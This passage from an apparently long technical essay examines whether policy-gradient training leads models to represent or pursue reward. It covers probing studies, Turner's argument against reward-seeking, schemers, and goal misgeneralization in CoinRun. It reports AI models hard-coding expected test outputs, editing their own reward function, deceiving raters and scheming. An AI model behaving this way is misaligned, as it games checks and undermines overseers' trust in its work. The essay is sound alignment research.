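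Losing an estimate of its chances of success should affect how long a model works, when it gives up or how often it checks its work, but should not leave it almost unable to do mathematics. A simpler explanation is that zeroing these features damages the model's computation in general. If the damage spoils one token in 500, a five-token factual answer has no spoiled tokens 99 percent of the time, but a 500-token solution has none only 37 percent of the time. Accuracy would then fall much more in mathematics than in recall, even if the features had nothing to do with reward. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the selected features may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on other responses might select different ones.

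Replacing each feature with its average value would be a gentler test than setting it to zero, because it removes the feature's information but keeps its usual level.

### Why the information might be there

Much of this information most likely comes from pretraining. A model trained on textbooks, exams and forum discussions probably learns to represent what kind of problem it has been given, which helps predict whether it will succeed. Choi and colleagues tested two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating another model's responses and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Their success rates could still be read, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78 on DAPO-Math. The model they imitated had been through reinforcement learning, however, so this result doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining. Lee and colleagues also found that their model could already verify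 attempts before reinforcement learning when given examples in the prompt, and that a similar group of attention heads was responsible.

A model may also need to know how likely it is to be right to choose its actions. Suppose its answer is right with probability q, and a further check would correct half of all wrong answers and leave right ones unchanged. The check raises the expected reward by 0.5 × (1 − q). If the extra tokens carry a penalty of 0.1, checking is worthwhile only when q is below 0.8, so the actor has to represent q at least well enough to tell whether it is below 0.8. Without a penalty, checking is never worse than stopping, and the actor can ignore q. That may be why reasoning models keep checking correct answers. A reward for correctness alone gives them little reason to stop unless they are close to a length limit.

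Xu and colleagues make a related argument. They start from the idealized policy that maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness, and infer that a capable policy may implicitly encode value. But as noted earlier, the idealized policy's probabilities reveal only advantages, so the argument gives a reason to look for advantages in the network, not for the level of expected reward.

Their second set of features fits this reading better. These *dopamine neurons*, named after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors, predict how much a paragraph of reasoning changes the model's chance of success. With a single reward at the end and no discount, that change is the advantage of writing the paragraph. But the signal is modest. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation averaged 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers kept only paragraphs that changed the estimated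 chance of success by more than 0.3.

Finally, reinforcement learning may have added the information or made it easier to read. Exact on-policy updates cannot teach the policy its success rate directly, but they can do so indirectly by raising the probability of successful responses. The model may then become more certain on the problems it solves, which would make its entropy a better indicator of its success rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism. Disabling the three heads had less effect on the original model than on the trained one, which may mean that training concentrated verification in fewer components.

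### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Fitting the same probe before and after reinforcement learning directly tests what the training adds. Xu and colleagues compared a pretrained model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one using GRPO and the other PPO. In each comparison, the two models shared about 44 percent of their top 1 percent of value neurons, against about 1 percent expected by chance. This suggests that much of the structure came from pretraining and that the choice between GRPO and PPO made little difference. But the overlap shows only where a probe finds information, not how much. A better test would be to run both models on the same texts and compare how well each model's features predict the trained model's success rate. If the pretrained model's features did equally well, reinforcement learning would have added nothing that the probe could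 read.

Training a network from scratch without a critic would rule out pretraining as the source, and an untrained network of the same design would again be a useful control. But results from small networks may not carry over to language models. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) trained both a small transformer and a pretrained language model with GRPO and tracked the part of their features that is common to all inputs. The small network lost most of that part within 300 steps, while the language model kept it. This part does not measure expected reward, but the difference shows that GRPO can affect surplus features differently in the two kinds of network.

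Testing whether a policy represents expected reward without being trained to predict it requires a network that shares no layers with a value head. The value head is usually a single linear layer, so the value loss makes value linearly readable from any shared features, and a linear probe would just relearn the value head. Removing the value direction from those features could still show that the policy uses it, but not that the policy gradient alone would have produced it.

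To find out whether a model uses its success rate, researchers would need to remove that information and little else. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes policies for the hidden state of their task, describes several useful controls:

- Compare the probe with always guessing the most common answer. If a model fails 80 percent of problems, a probe with 90 percent accuracy has closed only half of the gap between guessing and perfection.
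- Train the same probe on arbitrary labels, to see how much a probe of that size can learn from any set of features.
- Test the probe on data that the policy did not generate, since a policy's own behavior can make a quantity easier to predict.
- Compare an edit along the probe's direction with an equally large edit in a random direction.

For a language model, the edit should change how long the model reasons or how often it checks its work, without ruining its answers to easy questions.

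Even these controls would not separate expected reward from the chance of being right, because with pass/fail rewards the two are the same number. A bonus that depends only on the prompt, such as the earlier 3 points for answers to medical questions, would separate them. The bonus doesn't affect the policy's update, but a probe trained on the raised rewards would still predict it, by detecting medical words and adding 3. The probe would get this information from its labels, not from anything the policy had learned about reward.

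An engineer could instead train two copies of a model, one with the bonus and one without, fit a probe to each using only non-medical questions, and then apply both probes to medical ones. If the copies are trained without a critic, the two predictions should be about the same. A network with a shared value head would be a useful comparison because the value loss trains it to predict rewards that include the bonus, so the probe's prediction should be higher for the copy trained with the bonus. None of the studies above included this test.

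## What does the invariance say about the goals a policy learns?

A probe can show that a network contains information about expected reward, but not that the network's behavior is directed at getting reward. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake. Much of the argument depends on how policy gradients use reward, so baseline invariance is relevant, but it settles only a narrower question.

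The best-known argument against expecting trained agents to seek reward is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. He argues that training is unlikely to make reward an agent's main motive.

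### Reward as a cause of behavior

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. During those actions, the network was processing information about trash, cans and its own grip, so training builds habits concerned with trash. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but nothing has trained it to act for the sake of the button, so it has no particular reason to press it. If it can foresee the effects, it has a reason not to, because pressing would teach it to press again and put away less trash.

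Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it should produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as earning reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care mainly about genetic fitness.

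Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that these proofs require the agent to keep trying everything, and no real agent does. Exploration matters for a softmax actor too, because the average update on an action's logit is π(k)A(k), the action's probability times its advantage. An action with an advantage of 100 points therefore has no effect on training if the actor never takes it.

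*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) restates the core of this argument, which is that the model never receives the reward. A program collects episodes, scores them and adjusts the weights, and the next episode starts with a slightly different network. On this view, training is more like breeding the dogs that sit on command than giving a dog biscuits. Ringer is objecting to a common story about deception, in which people reward answers they approve of, models want more reward, and so models learn to deceive people.

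Ringer still thinks training can produce deception. People may approve of a deceptive answer by mistake, which makes such answers more common. Training may also happen to produce a model with an internal goal that correlates with approval, and deception may serve that goal.

### Which steps need the invariance?

None of these steps depends on baseline invariance.

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
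|---|---|
| The network does not receive its reward while acting | Reward is not an input |
| Reward changes the network by making some actions more likely | The policy gradient, with or without a baseline |
| Training builds habits about trash, not about reward | What the network already represents |
| A robot that understands the button leaves it alone | The robot's existing goals and its foresight |

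The third step needs the most care. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. For a softmax actor, the average gradient on the weight from feature hⱼ to the logit of action k is π(k)A(k)hⱼ, which can be large even when the weight is zero. An update can therefore connect an action to a feature that played no part in choosing it. If the robot's network represented the button while the robot was grabbing trash, training could link that representation to grabbing trash.

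Whether reward is an input and whether its level affects training are also separate questions, as four kinds of network show.

| Network | Is reward an input? | Does the level of reward in a state affect its average update? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor separate from the critic | No | No |
| Actor that observes its previous reward | Yes | No |
| Actor that shares layers with a critic | No | Yes, through the value loss |
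| Q-learning network | No | Yes |

The answers in the last column assume on-policy data for the actors and a baseline that serves only as a baseline.

This distinction clears up an exchange in the comments on Ringer's post. One reader pointed out that many algorithms also train a value function, which learns directly from rewards. Ringer replied that baselines and advantages are used only when the program scores the episodes, so the policy still never receives a reward. The reader agreed about the policy but said part of the agent does receive rewards. Another reader noted that the actor and critic often share weights, so the actor gets the information anyway.

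Ringer's reply is correct for every row of the table where reward is not an input. But a network without a reward input can still learn how much reward to expect, as a Q-learning network does when it learns to estimate return. For a separate actor, baseline invariance supports a stronger claim than Ringer's, because even the indirect signal omits the level of reward. For a shared network, the second reader's point is reasonable, although the available information may not affect the actor's choices.

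### Two goals with the same updates

Suppose a program places the warehouse robot at random in one of the two storerooms compared earlier. In the red room, the crate is worth 10 points and the box 5, and in the blue room, each is worth 1,000 points more. If the robot takes each item half the time, the crate's advantage is +2.5 and the average update on its logit is +1.25 in both rooms.

A robot whose goal is to get crates and a robot whose goal is to get reward would both learn to take the crate, but they could behave differently after training.

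| Situation | Goal: collect crates | Goal: collect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red room, in training | Takes the crate | Takes the crate |
| Blue room, in training | Takes the crate | Takes the crate |
| New hall with a door to each room, red one nearer | Goes to the red room | Goes to the blue room, if it knows that room pays more |
| New chance to edit the record of its points | Ignores it | Edits the record |

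A separate actor cannot learn from the average update that the blue room gives more reward. A robot that prefers the blue room for that reason must have learned it some other way, such as through layers its actor shares with a critic. Training therefore does not favor a goal defined by the level of reward, such as being in a room where items are valuable, over one defined by differences in reward, such as taking the better item.

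This restriction is weaker when a policy's earlier actions affect which situations it reaches. As in the original warehouse, if a robot chose between the doors in training, the difference in reward between the rooms would become a difference between its actions, and it would learn to prefer the blue door. The restriction is strictest for a language model that answers one prompt at a time, because the model does not choose its prompts.

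The invariance also gives no reason to expect training to produce crate collectors rather than reward collectors. A reward collector chooses whichever action earns more, so adding 1,000 points to every item in a room changes neither its choice nor its training.

Two goals produce the same average update only if their advantages match. If the crate and the box are worth 10 and 5 in one room and 2 and 1 in another, the ranking is the same in both, but when the policy picks each object half the time, the first room's average update is five times as large. Identical advantages determine only the push on each logit, and how the parameters respond depends on the features the network already has. So when two goals agree throughout training, the starting weights, the architecture and the random order of samples determine which goal the network ends up closer to.

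### The case for reward-seeking

The strongest reply to Turner is that reward almost never matches the intended task exactly. Suppose a rater slightly prefers confident wording. Answers written to be correct average 0.70 points, and answers written to please this rater average 0.75. If a model uses each approach half the time, the second has an advantage of +0.025. The baseline doesn't change this, and the model doesn't have to discover anything as unusual as a reward button. A model that understands its raters and uses that understanding gets slightly more reward across many ordinary prompts.

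How fast such an approach spreads depends on how often the model already uses it, and an approach with zero probability never spreads. In a simplified case with one logit per approach and exact average updates, an approach that starts at 0.1 percent takes about nine times as many updates to reach 50 percent as one that starts at 1 percent.

The answer therefore depends on whether a model thinks about its scoring before training rewards it for doing so. Turner asked why an early agent would think that putting away trash leads to reward any more than it leads to the walls being blue. His argument is persuasive for a network that starts from random weights, but a language model has been trained on text about graders, exams and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analyzed this case. He no longer applies the argument to language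 models and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) discusses models that aim to do well by whatever standard selects them, including reward-seekers. Their single goal applies in every context, so training might reinforce it on every task, while a liking for neat code is useful only in programming. Turner had raised the same possibility for agents trained on everything from mazes to sonnets, but added that training selects equally hard for doing each activity well.

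Redwood Research compares these models with *schemers*, which seek reward in training only as a means to a long-term goal of their own. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, roughly "stop if this no longer serves my goal", which might atrophy if the model never uses it in training. The policy gradient alone puts no average pressure on such unused features, so weight decay or interference from other learning would have to cause the atrophy.

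There is also reason to expect reward-seeking to stall. An agent that already cares about something else and foresees its own training could avoid situations where reward would change it, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Avoiding them would keep π(k), and so the update, near zero. This is plausible for a rare and conspicuous temptation such as a reward button, but much less so for a rater's mild preference for confident wording, which affects nearly every answer.

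A clumsy first attempt at exploiting the reward may also earn less than the model's usual behavior. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023) describes this problem for good behavior. A model might earn the most for mentioning a party at one particular restaurant but never learn to do so, because PPO penalizes attempts that earn less than the model already does. The post attributes this to the comparison with the value estimate. But removing the baseline would not help on average, because a softmax actor lowers the probability of below-average actions with or without a baseline.

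### Models that reason about their scoring

Deployed language models have provided some evidence since 2025. Models trained with reinforcement learning often pass tests in unintended ways, such as by writing the expected outputs into a program instead of solving the problem. Some models' written reasoning also includes references to tests, graders or reward.

We would expect the first of these behaviors from the policy gradient. If honest attempts at a hard problem pass 10 percent of the time and a shortcut always passes, the shortcut earns 0.9 more reward on average. If honest attempts pass 95 percent of the time, it earns only 0.05 more. Training on problems that are too hard for the model should therefore favor shortcuts most, whatever baseline the program subtracts.

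The written reasoning is harder to interpret. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may mean that it should do well. It may be repeating what it has read about how AI systems talk, or it may want reward as a means to something else. It may also value reward for its own sake, which is the only one of these possibilities that Turner argued against. All four can produce the same text and the same actions.

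The dispute is also partly about definitions. A model that takes shortcuts to get reward without completing its task resembles Turner's reward optimizer, but if it could not have solved the problem, it did not give up task completion for reward. Turner has since distinguished *specification gaming*, finding unintended solutions that score well, from attempts to control the reward signal. By that standard, there is little evidence of reward-seeking. When Anthropic researchers trained a model on tasks that progressed from easily found gaming, such as flattery, to more blatant forms, it then edited its own reward function in well under 1 percent of trials.

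That result is somewhat reassuring about tampering, but it is weaker evidence about the wider worry, because a model can care about its score and still never touch the code that computes it if ordinary shortcuts are easier. A more informative test would offer a model the choice between finishing a task for no reward and leaving it unfinished for full reward, in many unrelated settings and without telling it to maximize anything.

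### An actor and a critic that disagree

Researchers can run such tests on small agents by changing the environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on video games in which the intended goal coincided with a simpler one, then changed the games so that the two goals differed. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent stays competent in the new setting but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

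| Game | Training | Changed test | Typical behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end of the level | Coin at a random place | Runs to the right end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze I | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese at a random place | Goes to the upper right corner |
| Maze II | Goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Goes to the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs |
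| Keys and Chests | Reward for opening chests, twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

The Maze II figure leaves out runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Neither goal in that game involves a fixed position, so the result shows a preference for color over shape.

Keys and Chests is closest to the example of the two rooms, because the goals agree only approximately in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares a goal that rewards only chests with one that rewards keys as well. Both goals lead to similar behavior when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, since every key is soon useful. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values keys takes long detours to collect ones it can't use.

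More varied training often fixed the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved behavior in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of a level learned to go for the coin anywhere in it. When the coin's position varies, an agent that ignores the coin sometimes misses the reward, so going for the coin has a higher advantage than going right. The maze agent, however, still used the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

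The agents did not completely ignore the coin. Even those trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated they would if it were invisible.

Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a CoinRun level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, although the researchers caution that the maps don't rule out some role for the coin.

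Finally, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. All 114 times the agent got there, it went through the wall and kept moving right. An actor heading for the place the critic rated highest would have stopped there or turned back. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

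One would expect this split, because different signals train the two outputs. The actor learns from differences in return between actions, and in training, moving right was better than the alternatives almost everywhere. The critic learns from the expected return itself, which was highest next to the wall. But the result doesn't prove that the different signals caused the split. "Move right" and "move to the wall" lead to the same actions in every training level, so the actor could have learned either. Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement more generally to different inductive biases, meaning that each component learns some patterns more readily than others.

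The actor and critic in these agents shared the convolutional layers that process the image, so the value loss shaped features the actor also used. The actor still did not follow the critic's estimates. Sharing layers can give an actor information about value, as Ringer's reader said, without making high value its goal.

It is also debatable whether "move right" is a goal at all, since an agent with a habit of pressing right whenever nothing blocks it would pass through the wall too. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether behavior is better predicted by assuming that the agent pursues some goal or that it follows a fixed set of reactions. They ran it only in a small grid world, on paths they had constructed to illustrate each case. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed. Nobody has applied it to the CoinRun agent, and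 Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

### Reading goals from a critic

The critic's high estimates at the wall were accurate during training, when an agent standing there was about to earn 10 points, but they became wrong when the coin moved. A critic predicts return based on the states and behavior it trained on, so the high estimates were mistaken predictions rather than preferences. Someone who inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall, which it never did.

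A PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so an engineer could delete the critic after training without changing the agent's behavior. In a Q-learning agent, or a program that plans by comparing estimated values, the estimates determine the actions, so they are much better evidence of what the system pursues than a PPO critic's estimates are. The same caution applies to expected reward that a probe finds in a language model's hidden states, because the model may not use it to choose its outputs. To learn what an actor pursues, researchers have to put it in situations where the candidate goals call for different actions and see which it takes.
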